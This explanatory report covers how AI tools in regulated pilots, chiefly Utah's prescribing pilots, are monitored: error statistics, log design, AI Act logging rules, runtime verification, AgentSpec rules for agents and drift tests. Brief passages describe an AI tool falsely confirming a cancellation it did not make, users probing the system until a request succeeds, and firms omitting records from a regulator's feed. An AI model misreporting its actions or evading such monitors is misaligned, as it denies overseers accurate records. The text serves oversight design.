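In the pilot described in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, doctors check a weekly sample.

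Nolla's first stage is shorter than Doctronic's, even though its AI has more to decide. Its milder drugs are a reasonable justification. A wrong cream will usually irritate the skin or waste a few weeks, while a wrong heart drug can kill. But some acne creams are unsuitable in pregnancy, so the questions asked before prescribing still matter.

According to the company, clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the AI's recommendations in earlier real-world cases. At exactly 96 percent, about 20 of the 500 patients in the second stage would receive something that the doctor, reviewing it afterward, would not have chosen. That would be acceptable if the disagreements were about which of two suitable creams to use, but not if the AI had mistaken another disease for acne, and the percentage doesn't show which kind they were.

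The office also improved some terms. Doctronic's 12 months began at signing, so more than two had passed before launch. Under the office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla's 12 months began when customers could use the product. Nolla also may not disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service.

The state can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the tool is a medical device under federal law, and whether it needed and received permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The AI office says its pilots don't interfere with the FDA's authority, which does not answer her questions.

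### What a run without errors can show

Suppose reviewers find no harmful error in the first 100 cases. If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the probability of *n* cases without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on *p* is the error rate at which this probability is 5 percent. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 cases without an error, the limit is therefore about 3 percent. If the tool's error rate were higher, reviewers would have had a more than 95 percent chance of finding at least one error.

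| Cases without a harmful error | Point in the Utah pilots | Upper limit on the error rate | Chance of meeting a 1-in-1,000 error at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | End of Nolla's first stage | 3% | 10% |
| 250 | End of Doctronic's original phase one | 1.2% | 22% |
| 600 | End of Nolla's second stage | 0.5% | 45% |
| 1,250 | End of Doctronic's original phase two | 0.24% | 71% |
| 3,000 | None | 0.1% | 95% |

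The same rule applies to evidence from before a trial. Doctronic's application cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI never invented clinical facts. That result is compatible with the AI inventing facts in up to 0.6 percent of consultations, and the study covered a different task.

Reviewers would need to check about 3,000 cases to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one error that occurs once in 1,000 cases. At 50 cases a week, that takes 60 weeks, longer than the first term of a Utah agreement. Reviewing only a sample of cases is slower still. If Doctronic's AI handled 1,000 renewals a month and made one such error each month, a year of 5 percent samples would have only a 46 percent chance of including at least one of the twelve errors, and 10 percent samples would have a 72 percent chance. For errors this rare, restricting what a tool can do probably protects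 patients better than review does. Nolla's AI, for example, can't prescribe tablets, so it can't prescribe a dangerous one however many cases it handles.

Requiring zero errors can also rule out a tool that might be better than the doctors. A tool that makes a harmful error in 0.5 percent of cases would fail a 250-case test about 71 percent of the time. If the regulator allows one error, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes roughly 470 cases instead of 300. The regulator should choose between these rules before the trial, because after an error it is easy to argue that it shouldn't count.

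### When the calculation misleads

The 3/*n* rule treats cases as independent draws from one population. Doctronic's original 250 cases would average fewer than two per drug across more than 170 drugs, and common drugs would supply most of them. If only 25 of the 250 were difficult, the rule would give a limit of 12 percent for difficult cases, not 1.2 percent. Counting by medication group only partly solves this problem. The agreement's drug list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban, a blood thinner whose dose can depend on age, weight and kidney function. If the groups follow those classes, aspirin renewals could count toward moving apixaban into the next phase. If prescriptions are counted instead of patients, 20 people who each renew five drugs would count as 100 cases but provide less evidence than 100 separate people.

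Reviewers also miss errors. If they catch 60 percent of the harmful ones, the upper limit on the harmful error rate becomes 5/*n*, or 5 percent after 100 clean cases, and the search for a 1-in-1,000 error takes 5,000 cases instead of 3,000. The AI and the reviewer may also miss the same errors. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examined whether Doctronic's renewals should depend on access to the health record held by the patient's usual in-person provider. If a patient forgets to mention kidney disease and nobody can see the record, the doctor may approve the same unsafe renewal as the AI, and the case will count as agreement.

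An update partway through a stage weakens the earlier evidence. In its proposal, Doctronic promises "continuous improvement", including feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training. If the company replaced the model after 150 of 250 cases, only the last 100 would be direct evidence about the new version, and its limit would be 3 percent. Running the new model on the stored requests in shadow mode could recover part of the lost evidence, but it wouldn't show how patients would have answered differently worded questions.

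Early patients may also differ from later ones. Doctronic's first users had to pass an online identity check and photograph a label, which probably favoured people comfortable with technology. Nolla's AI works from facial images, so the reviewers should know how many of the first 100 patients had dark skin. Doctronic and the office agreed to postpone collecting some data, including data on effects in specific patient groups, while they concentrated on core safety measures. That saves work early on, but the first gate could open before anyone knows which patients the evidence covers.

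Finally, some users will try to make the system fail. An outside team that attacked Doctronic's system found potential vulnerabilities, although the office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. Someone who wants drugs they shouldn't have can keep trying until one request works, so even if the system handles a series of ordinary patients without error, such attempts could still succeed often.

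## Building the monitor into the application

A staged release produces evidence only if the application records what the AI did and what happened next. Whoever builds the monitor has to decide where to collect the data, whether the software should stop a bad output or only record it, and who may read the results.

### Where monitors can sit

For a tool that renews prescriptions, there are six main places to collect data:

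| Position | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Missing answers, odd requests, a new mix of patients | Facts the patient left out; whether the decision was right |
| The model's internal signals | Signs that the model is uncertain | Confident mistakes |
| Outputs | A drug that isn't on the list, a blank field, an impossible dose | Plausible errors; what people do with the output |
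| Actions through other software | Prescriptions sent, records changed | Bad advice that leads to no recorded action |
| Users' edits | Errors that a doctor corrects | Errors that a doctor accepts |
| Later outcomes | Actual harm, such as a hospital admission | Harm that nobody reports; often the cause |

A language model's internal signals include the probability it calculates for each word it might write next. Low probabilities can be a sign of guessing. A provider that runs its own model can record these probabilities. A hospital that rents a model through a vendor usually receives little more than the text, so it can't monitor these signals unless the contract gives it access.

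Monitoring an AI's actions is most useful when the AI operates other software by itself. For example, a tool might send a patient confirmation that it has cancelled a prescription when it has not. The confirmation and the pharmacy's record each look fine on their own, so the monitor has to compare them to find the error.

Outcomes are usually the best evidence, but they arrive after the harm. If a patient forgets to mention kidney disease and the doctor approves the renewal, a monitor at any of the first five positions would detect nothing unusual. A blood test might reveal the mistake weeks later. An independent source to check against is often more useful than another monitoring position. For example, a monitor that could compare the patient's answers with an existing health record could catch this mistake at the start.

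### Blocking an output or reading the log later

A blocking check holds back an output until the output passes. The alternative is to release the output and check the log afterwards.

Suppose the tool handles 10,000 renewals a month, of which 100 are harmful. An automatic check catches 60 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2 percent of the good ones. If the check blocks flagged renewals, it stops 60 harmful ones before they reach the pharmacy but delays 198 good ones until someone has looked at them. If it runs on the log overnight instead, it delays nobody. But if half the patients collect their tablets the same day, they will already have about 30 of the 60 harmful prescriptions it catches when the alerts arrive. Either way, staff have 258 flagged renewals to review, and the check misses the other 40 harmful ones.

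The hospital therefore has to weigh 30 patients getting the wrong tablets against 198 patients facing a short delay. The monitor should clearly block flagged outputs about heart drugs, but if the problem is only clumsy wording in a draft note, the hospital can read the log instead.

A blocking check also has to be fast, because the user is waiting. A simple rule takes milliseconds, while an LLM judge can take several seconds and costs money on every case. A program that reads logs can take longer, run expensive checks on a sample, and compare cases. It might detect that one person has made forty requests under different names, which no check on a single request would reveal.

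The team should also decide in advance what the application does if the blocking check crashes. It can let renewals through unchecked or stop them all, which leaves patients without tablets. Either choice can be reasonable. The log should record which renewals went through while the check was down.

### What to log

A usable record lets someone reconstruct a case months later without asking the people involved. For the renewal tool, it could look like this:

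| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Case number and time | Request 20417, 14:02 |
| Versions | Model 3.2, prompt 18, drug list 7 |
| Input reference | Link to the patient's answers and label photo, with a digital fingerprint of each file |
| Output | "Renew for 90 days", with the reason the tool gave |
| Action | Prescription sent to the pharmacy at 14:03 |
| Human decision | Doctor shortened it to 30 days at 14:40, after seeing the tool's answer |
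| Later outcome | Abnormal kidney test, added six weeks later |

A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If the log stores a link and a fingerprint, it doesn't need a copy of the patient's data, though the hospital must then preserve the original files. The case number links outcomes to requests, which is necessary because outcomes arrive late and from other systems. If the laboratory's result can't be matched to request 20417, the monitor can't use it.

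Leaving the model's version number out of the log can make a change in the error rate impossible to explain. Suppose 4 percent of a hospital's 2,000 draft notes contained a serious error in March. In April the provider moves a random half of the notes to a new model, and the hospital's overall rate rises to 6 percent. The old model may still be at 4 percent and the new one at 8, in which case the provider should switch back. Or both may be at 6 percent because the hospital changed its record template, in which case switching back would not help. Both explanations produce the same overall rate, so the provider can't tell them apart without a record of which model wrote each note.

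A model's name is not enough to identify what produced an output, because a vendor can update the model without changing its name, and a small edit to the prompt can change the output as much as a new model does. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the AI Act, recommends giving a unique identifier to each dataset and to each run that produced a model, so that engineers can trace an unwanted output to the data behind it.

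### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, carry out post-market monitoring, and watch the system in use. Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, an annotated copy of the law, gives the postponed start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

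The Act prescribes specific log fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. Providers of other systems choose their own fields. A log probably needs version numbers to reveal a substantial modification, though Article 12 doesn't mention them.

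Three other articles say what to do with the logs:

- Article 19 makes providers keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law says otherwise. Financial firms keep them with the records that financial law already requires.
- Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. It also makes them monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and suspend its use and alert the provider and the authorities if they suspect a serious risk.
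- Article 72 makes providers carry out post-market monitoring throughout the system's lifetime, under a written plan.

Articles 19 and 26 take effect on the same dates as Article 12. Article 72 concerns the same high-risk systems, so in practice it will matter from those dates too.

Six months is too short a time to keep records when the correct answer can take years to learn, as it can for a loan. But data protection law limits how long anyone may keep personal data. A sensible compromise is to delete the text of a case after some months and keep a shorter record of the time, versions, action and human decision for years. The hospital could then still calculate error rates once outcomes are known, although it could no longer read the case to find out what went wrong.

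The phrase "under their control" leaves another gap, because if the provider rents its model from another company, the most detailed logs may be on that company's servers. The provider should arrange access to them by contract before launch.

### Checking fixed rules while the system runs

Some requirements are exact enough for software to check against the log as it grows. Engineers call this runtime verification, and it suits AI well. Bollig (2026) explains in *Runtime Verification* that it needs only the events of the actual run, so it works even when nobody has a reliable model of the system's inner workings.

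Take the rule that every request the tool refuses must reach a human within ten minutes. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, expresses it like this:

G(refused → F[0,10] human)

G means "at every point in the run", the arrow means "if … then", and F[0,10] means "at some point within the next ten minutes". The formula doesn't distinguish between requests, so if the tool refuses two and only one reaches a nurse, that single event satisfies the rule for both. The monitor therefore needs a separate copy of the rule for each request number.

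Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, define three verdicts. A rule is true, or kept, if it will hold however the run continues. It is false, or broken, if no continuation could make it hold. Otherwise it is undecided. Here is a short run with three refused requests, A, B and C:

| Time | Event | A | B | C | Rule for all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Tool refuses A | Undecided | | | Undecided |
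| 09:04 | A reaches a nurse | Kept | | | Undecided |
| 09:06 | Tool refuses B | Kept | Undecided | | Undecided |
| 09:15 | Tool refuses C | Kept | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Just after 09:16 | Nothing happens | Kept | Broken | Undecided | Broken |
| 09:20 | Log ends | Kept | Broken | Undecided | Broken |

The rule for all requests can never be judged "kept" while the service runs, because the next refusal might break it. Bauer and colleagues find the same for a rule that a system must acknowledge every request within five time units. They argue that a monitor with only two verdicts misleads people. Dashboards often have this fault. A green light that covers both "kept" and "undecided" would have hidden request B's long wait until it was too late to help.

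The row in which nothing happens matters too, because a monitor that runs only when a new event arrives would not have detected the missed deadline at 09:16. If the tool had crashed and stopped logging, the monitor might never have detected the missed deadline. Bollig uses a similar example to show that a monitor may need a timer as well as a stream of events.

### Why watching can't settle some rules

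If the hospital drops the deadline and requires only that every refused request eventually reaches a human, no finite log can show whether the system follows the rule. If request B has waited a week, a nurse might still open it tomorrow. Even if every request so far has reached a nurse, the next one might not.

Such rules are common. When Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 97 published formulas from software projects, 43 of the monitors could only ever return "undecided". Adding a deadline to the rule usually solves this problem, but the length of the deadline then has to be justified. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025) shows that for one class of timed rules, software can calculate in advance how many events and how much time must pass before a verdict is possible, though no algorithm can do this for a more general class.

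Missing data cause a different problem. In one of Bollig's examples, a faulty run and a fault-free run look identical to the observer, however long the observer watches. The note-writing tool has this problem if the log contains only the drafts, because a note that leaves out an allergy looks the same as a note about a patient who has none. Logging other data as well, such as the recording or the patient's existing allergy list, would fix this. In another of Bollig's examples, every fault shows up eventually, but there is no upper limit on the delay. The case is similar when a missed allergy surfaces only in some future emergency.

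Many important requirements concern how a system behaves over many runs rather than in a single one. For example, checking whether a tool treats two groups of patients equally well takes statistical tests across many cases.

### Enforcing rules on AI agents

Runtime rules can also block actions. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a rule language for AI agents, which are language models that act through other software. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money (trigger) and the recipient isn't a verified family member (condition), the software prompts the user to confirm (response). Other responses can stop the agent, run a preset action, or make the model reconsider its plan. AgentSpec checks rules before an action, after its result comes back, and when the agent finishes.

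The researchers tested it on three kinds of agent. They gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories, and wrote a rule for each category. The agent refused many of them but tried to run code for 422. The rules flagged 333 of these attempts, or 79 percent. In two categories, the rules flagged nothing because the agent's code did not contain the flaw the instructions asked for. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged 91 percent of attempts. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 through as harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm.

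Without rules, a simulated household robot completed up to 79 percent of hazardous tasks, depending on the category. The rules stopped it from completing any, but they also lowered its success rate on safe tasks from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. For a self-driving system, rules adapted from earlier work kept the car within the law in all eight test scenarios.

Evaluating the conditions took under 3 milliseconds on average, compared with about 25 seconds for a typical run of the coding agent. The evaluation time doesn't include the response. If the software asks a person to confirm, the agent waits for an answer.

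These results show that simple rules can stop known dangers with little overhead. They are weaker evidence about unknown dangers, because the researchers based the rules on the test sets' descriptions of the risks. When a language model, OpenAI's o1, wrote the rules instead, they caught 87 percent of the risky code and kept the car within the law in five of the eight scenarios. Some of o1's rules protected only the files it had seen in examples. Another rule banned the robot from pouring any liquid, which would also stop it from watering a plant.

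A hospital could probably write good rules for the actions it already worries about, such as sending a prescription for a drug that isn't on the list. It would still need people to read ordinary cases to find dangers that no rule covers.

### Who may read the data

The hospital needs full records because it treats the patients. The provider needs enough detail to reproduce a fault, including the input and the versions, but rarely needs the patient's name. A regulator mostly needs counts, alarms and a way to open individual cases when the counts look wrong. The hospital can use an outside monitor, such as FAMOS, the monitoring service from Newton's Tree that entered the AI Airlock.

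Software can enforce these divisions. *Engineering a Governance-Aware AI Sandbox* (Waseem, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype platform on which companies and universities test AI together. The platform checks each user's role before passing a request to an AI service, keeps each organisation's data separate, and stores approvals and audit logs as evidence for later evaluations. It is a technical sandbox, so no regulator supervises the trials, but the same design could give a regulator an account with its own access limits.

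Most schemes rely on the company to provide information to the regulator. Doctronic sends Utah monthly reports, and Article 21 of the AI Act requires a provider to give an authority access to its logs after a reasoned request. Both arrangements let the company prepare what the regulator reads, a step that a direct feed would remove.

### Embedded supervision

Raphael Auer, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, proposed such a feed for finance in *Embedded supervision* (2019). The proposal applies to markets that record trades on a distributed ledger, a shared record that many parties hold and update by agreed rules. A supervisor could read the ledger and automatically calculate whether a bank holds enough capital, without waiting for the bank to compile a report. Access would depend on the task. One authority might see individual transactions, while another would see only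 a bank's total exposure. Cryptography could prove that the total is correct without revealing the trades behind it.

A firm that knows the supervisor is reading the ledger has a reason to falsify it. In Auer's model, outside parties therefore verify each block of transactions and lose a deposit if they later help to undo it. The supervisor can trust the record only if these deposits exceed anything a cheat could gain. For example, if reversing a day's trades would save one bank €10 million, the verifiers need more than €10 million at stake, and more still if the reversal would also hide a breach of the capital rules. Auer adds that the law must guarantee the link between an entry and the real asset, and that the system should keep compliance affordable for small firms.

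His paper is a theoretical model, but automated trade surveillance already uses part of the idea. FINRA, the private body that oversees US brokers, runs software on reports of trades in US securities markets to detect signs of manipulation, such as a trader who places and cancels orders to move a price. People then investigate the alerts. The software can detect these signs because every trade has the same few fields, such as price, quantity and time. Brokers and exchanges also report separately, so FINRA can compare their reports.

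An AI application has neither advantage, because a draft note is free text and one company usually writes the whole log. Auer's deposits wouldn't help, since there are no independent verifiers to lose them. A regulator could read some facts about an AI system directly, such as how many prescriptions it issued, how often doctors overruled it and which version was running. But a live feed alone wouldn't show whether the prescriptions were right.

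### Objections to a direct feed

Privacy is the most obvious objection, because medical conversations are sensitive and a regulator's copy would give thieves another target. Sending only totals solves much of this, although a count of one harmful renewal at a village clinic may still identify the patient. Totals also leave out the text of the failed cases, which is the evidence a regulator needs most when something goes wrong. It seems reasonable to send totals continuously and to open individual cases only for a stated reason, with a record of who looked.

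Companies also worry about trade secrets. A prompt can take months to develop, and detailed logs could show a competitor how the product operates. But a regulator can track most changes through version numbers and fingerprints, and ask for the prompt itself only during an investigation.

The hardest problem is that the company controls the feed. It decides what the software records, so it can leave out a clinic, a type of request or a week that would look bad. Fingerprints can't reveal a case that the software never recorded, but they can reveal later tampering. If each record includes the fingerprint of the one before it, and the regulator holds a copy of the latest fingerprint, changing an old record means the fingerprints no longer match.

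The regulator needs a second source of data to find those cases. If the pharmacies received 1,000 prescriptions from the tool and the feed contains only 960, the other 40 need an explanation. The regulator can also submit test requests without warning and check that they appear in the feed. The terms of the trial should include both methods, because a company with something to hide would have little reason to agree to them later.

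Even an accurate feed covers only the application that produces it. Auer notes that a bank may also trade in markets outside the ledger, and that its managers must remain responsible for reporting those trades. Similarly, a hospital doctor who finds the approved tool too slow might paste the consultation into a chatbot on a personal phone. The regulator might see the number of drafts fall, but the feed wouldn't show why.

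## Detecting changes in data, performance and treatment of groups

Once an application has good records, its supervisors can check whether its inputs have changed, whether it is making more errors, and whether one group of patients is getting worse results while everyone else's stay the same.

Software can check inputs for changes as soon as they arrive. Counting errors requires labelled cases, meaning cases where someone has established the right answer, and comparing groups requires enough labelled cases from each group. Checking inputs takes much less work, but a change in the inputs doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen, nor do stable inputs prove that it hasn't.

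### Measuring a change in the inputs

The usual measure of changes in data is the population stability index. Banks use it to check credit scorecards, the models that estimate how likely a borrower is to default. A bank may have to wait 12 months to learn who defaulted (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023, *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*). In the meantime, it can at least check whether its customers still resemble the people whose records it used to build the scorecard.

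The bank sorts customers into bins, such as age bands. If q is a bin's share of customers at the start and p is its share now, the index is

PSI = Σ (p − q) ln(p/q)

Suppose the ages of the patients whose notes a hospital's AI tool drafts change like this:

| Age | Share at the start (q) | Share now (p) | (p − q) ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| 40 to 64 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
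| 65 and over | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

Because p − q and ln(p/q) always have the same sign, no term can be negative, and changes in different bins can't cancel out. By convention, a value below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 means moderate change, and anything higher means a change that calls for action. The hospital's 0.063 would not trigger a warning, even though the share of patients aged 65 and over has grown by half.

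These lines are only a convention. Du Pisanie and colleagues credit them to a text by Lewis, and *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper line at 0.2 instead of 0.25. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, points out that fixed lines have no statistical justification, because the index also varies by chance, and the amount of chance variation depends on the number of cases and bins. If nothing has changed, and the two samples contain n and m cases sorted into r bins, then

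nm/(n + m) × PSI

approximately follows a chi-square distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom. With three bins and 100 patients in each sample, chance alone produces an index above 0.12 about 5 percent of the time, so 0.063 is unremarkable. With 1,000 patients in each sample, the 5 percent point drops to 0.012, and 0.063 is far beyond what chance would produce. With ten bins and only 100 patients in each sample, chance pushes the index past the 0.1 warning line about four times in five.

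Ba also warns against treating the starting shares as exact when they come from a sample. With five bins and two samples of equal size, that mistake raises the false alarm rate from 5 percent to about 31.5 percent.

Replacing the convention with a significance test creates the opposite problem in large samples, where the test can flag changes too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among a bank's customers rises from 50 to 50.5 percent in a sample of 100,000. A standard test gives a p-value of 0.15 percent, so the change is almost certainly real, but it is too small to justify rebuilding a model. As one alternative, they suggest adding up the smaller of the two shares in each bin. For the hospital this gives 40 + 30 + 20 = 90 percent, which a manager can read as a 90 percent overlap between the old and new patients.

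Small bins can also distort the index. If a bin's share falls from 2 percent to 0.1 percent, it adds 0.057 to the index, while a fall of the same 1.9 percentage points from 50 percent adds less than 0.001. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that one small bin can dominate the index and trigger false alarms. An empty bin makes the index infinite. For small bins, Ba proposes using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that stays finite.

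### Why changed inputs don't settle the question of accuracy

The hospital's index of 0.063 is compatible with an unchanged, higher or lower rate of serious errors. If the tool makes a serious error in 4 percent of notes at every age, the shift towards older patients does not change the overall rate. If it makes one in 3 percent of notes for the youngest band, 4 percent for the middle band and 9 percent for the oldest, the overall rate rises from 4.5 to 5.1 percent. If its error rate is lowest for older patients, the overall rate falls.

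It's also hard to guess by looking at the data which changes will harm a model's performance. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and then gave it distorted ones. Moving the digit within the image was the only distortion that consistently raised the error rate beyond the margin they had set, though it is arguably the one that would trouble a person least. In a second experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the thickest was consistently harmful.

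Accuracy can also fall while the inputs look stable. For example, inflation may reduce customers' ability to repay overdue debts without changing the recorded characteristics that a bank's debt-collection model uses. Changes in the inputs can also offset each other. If one characteristic shifts towards lower risk and another towards higher risk, the average predicted risk may barely change, and a bank that monitors only that average would miss both shifts.

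Sometimes only the measurement has changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a scorecard that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender enters the market and checks everybody's file for marketing, every applicant gains an enquiry and looks riskier, even though their actual risk is the same. The stability index doesn't show whether a shift comes from this or from a real change in the customers. When an alarm about inputs goes off, it is therefore sensible to find out what changed and label some of the new cases.

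### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

Suppose the hospital does label cases, and wants to know if more than 5 percent of its notes contain a serious error. An ordinary significance test at the 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if it is run once, with the number of cases fixed in advance. But monitoring means repeating the test. If the true error rate is exactly at the limit and the hospital tests a fresh sample every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93 percent.

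Pooling all the data so far slows the rise in false alarms, because each check then overlaps with the last, but doesn't stop it. The measured error rate still moves up and down by chance, and the hospital raises the alarm the first time it moves far enough. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with an ordinary statistical bound that should fail 10 percent of the time. It failed at that rate when they checked it once, but when they kept recalculating it as the data grew to 1,000 cases, the share of runs with a false alarm quickly passed 10 percent.

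The hospital could make each test stricter. With 52 planned tests a year, it could run each at about the 0.1 percent level and keep the yearly risk of a false alarm under 5 percent. But it would have to fix the number of tests in advance, and it would detect real changes late because this correction ignores how correlated the tests are.

### A test that allows continuous looking

In a better method, the hospital keeps a running score that starts at 1. It multiplies the score by 2 for each labelled note that contains a serious error and by 0.947 for each one that doesn't. It raises the alarm if the score ever reaches 20.

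The multipliers compare an error rate of 10 percent with one of 5 percent. An error is twice as likely at the higher rate (0.10/0.05 = 2), and a correct note is slightly less likely (0.90/0.95 ≈ 0.947). If the true rate is 5 percent, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1, so the score behaves like the money of a gambler who makes only fair bets. A gambler who starts with €1 and can't borrow has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching €20. The hospital can therefore check the score after every note, for as long as it likes, and its chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5 percent.

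If the true rate is 10 percent, the logarithm of the score grows on average by 0.1 × ln 2 + 0.9 × ln(0.90/0.95) ≈ 0.0207 per note. It has to reach ln 20 ≈ 3.0, so the alarm sounds after roughly 145 labelled notes on average, or slightly more because the score usually jumps past 20.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- While the system is working acceptably, each new note has at most a 5 percent chance of an error, whatever happened before it. Clusters break this assumption. If one bad template causes ten errors in a row, the score rises 1,024-fold, even if the average for the year stays below 5 percent.
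- The labelled notes are a random sample of the notes in use. If clinicians label mainly the notes that someone complained about, the score will shoot up.
- The labels are right. If the true error rate is 4 percent but reviewers wrongly mark 3 percent of the good notes as faulty, the measured rate will be about 6.9 percent.
- The hospital chooses each multiplier before it sees the label.

The choice of multipliers also determines which changes the test can find. The table compares the original pair with a gentler one, designed to detect a rate of 7 percent:

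| True error rate | Labelled notes before the alarm, multipliers 2 and 0.947 | Labelled notes before the alarm, multipliers 1.4 and 0.979 |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | May never come | About 800 |
| 8% | About 525 | About 410 |
| 10% | About 145 | About 205 |
| 15% | About 50 | About 90 |

With the original multipliers, the score tends to shrink whenever the true rate is below about 7.2 percent. A hospital that used them could have a rate of 7 percent, well over its limit, for years without an alarm. Any such method is slow to detect small changes. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives that a more general test also takes longer to detect a harmful change when the change is smaller.

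A long good record also delays the alarm. If the tool runs at a 4 percent error rate for 500 labelled notes, the score typically drops to a few millionths. If the rate then jumps to 10 percent, the score has to climb back first, so the alarm takes about 730 notes instead of 145.

The standard remedy, CUSUM, resets the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This weakens the guarantee, because a false alarm will eventually occur and the hospital can control only how long that takes on average. If it wants an average of at least 20,000 labelled notes between false alarms, it can raise the threshold from 20 to 20,000. It would then need about 480 notes to detect a jump to 10 percent, no matter how long the system had performed well beforehand.

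### From a simple score to general methods

The idea of multiplying likelihoods goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s. Podkopaev and Ramdas developed it into a general method for deployed AI models. The method is designed to detect only those changes in the data that raise the error rate by more than a chosen tolerance. It can also track graded measures of error, such as how far a predicted probability was from the outcome.

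The method compares the live error rate with an estimate of the error rate before release. The software calculates a lower bound on the live rate that remains valid however often anyone checks it. It raises an alarm when that bound exceeds an upper bound on the pre-release rate plus a tolerance. In one simulation, 1,000 labelled cases from before release left an uncertainty of about 2.5 percentage points, and the tolerance was 5 points. The lower bound on the live rate therefore had to rise about 7.5 points above the measured pre-release rate to trigger the alarm. Testing fewer cases before release increases the uncertainty and makes the monitor less sensitive.

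*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a newer technique, weighted conformal martingales. For each labelled case, the software measures the prediction error and ranks it among the errors on a set of reference cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The software multiplies a running score according to the ranks, much as in the hospital's test, and the score grows when the ranks stop looking random. If the alarm is set to go off at a score of *c*, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 1/*c*.

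When the mix of inputs changes mildly, the software gives more weight to the reference cases that resemble the new ones, which is meant to prevent needless alarms. A second score, calculated from the inputs alone, helps find the cause of an alarm. The researchers illustrate this with a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the patients become somewhat younger, the software adapts. If they become far older than any in the reference data, both scores rise. If a new microbe makes children unusually ill, only the main score rises, which suggests concept drift.

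To measure speed, the researchers introduced harmful changes of this last kind into three datasets, ran each experiment 200 times and compared their method with those of Podkopaev and Ramdas. The table gives the average number of cases between the change and the alarm:

| Data | WATCH, at most 1% chance of ever alarming falsely | Podkopaev and Ramdas, same guarantee | WATCH, 20,000 cases on average before a false alarm | Podkopaev and Ramdas, same average |
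|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Under the strict guarantee, WATCH was three to nearly five times faster. Under the looser guarantee, which is probably closer to what a hospital would use for years of monitoring, WATCH was clearly faster on only one dataset, though it also needed much less computing. The unweighted version of the technique was as fast as the weighted one, so the benefit of weighting is fewer needless alarms. In a test on the medical spending data, the unweighted version raised an alarm over a change that had made the predictions safer.

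The guarantee for the weighted version has a more complicated basis than the one for the hospital's simple score. Early versions of the paper omitted a necessary assumption, roughly that new cases may depend on which cases came before but not on their order. The researchers later found a counterexample with three observations and corrected the theorem. They say the experiments are unaffected, but a regulator that relies on such a guarantee should still check which assumptions it needs and whether they hold in the clinic.

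### When the right answer comes late

All these tests rely on labelled cases, so late labels delay the alarm whichever test is used. If a bank makes 1,000 loans a month and waits a year to learn each outcome, it will have made about 12,000 loans after a harmful change before it can check the prediction for the first of them.

Late labels can also arrive in a misleading order. A bank typically counts a loan as a default after three missed payments within 12 months, so it may learn of a default in the fourth month but can't confirm a good loan until the twelfth. If it updates the score as results come in, the first results from every month's loans will all be defaults, and the score will rise sharply. The bank has to wait until all the loans from a given month are 12 months old before it includes them in the score.

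Some methods estimate accuracy without labels. If a model attaches a probability to each answer, and those probabilities have been reliable in the past, their average is an estimate of its accuracy. For example, an average confidence of 92 percent suggests errors in about 8 percent of cases. The hospital can also weight the error rate it measured for each age band by the new mix of ages, which gave the 5.1 percent in the earlier example.

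Both estimates assume that the error rate among similar cases has stayed the same. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that such assumptions are impossible to verify and often unrealistic. During an epidemic, for example, both the number of people with a disease and its typical symptoms may change. Without labels, no method can detect concept drift that leaves the inputs and outputs looking the same. These estimates are useful for deciding which cases to label first, but they are weak evidence that a system is safe.

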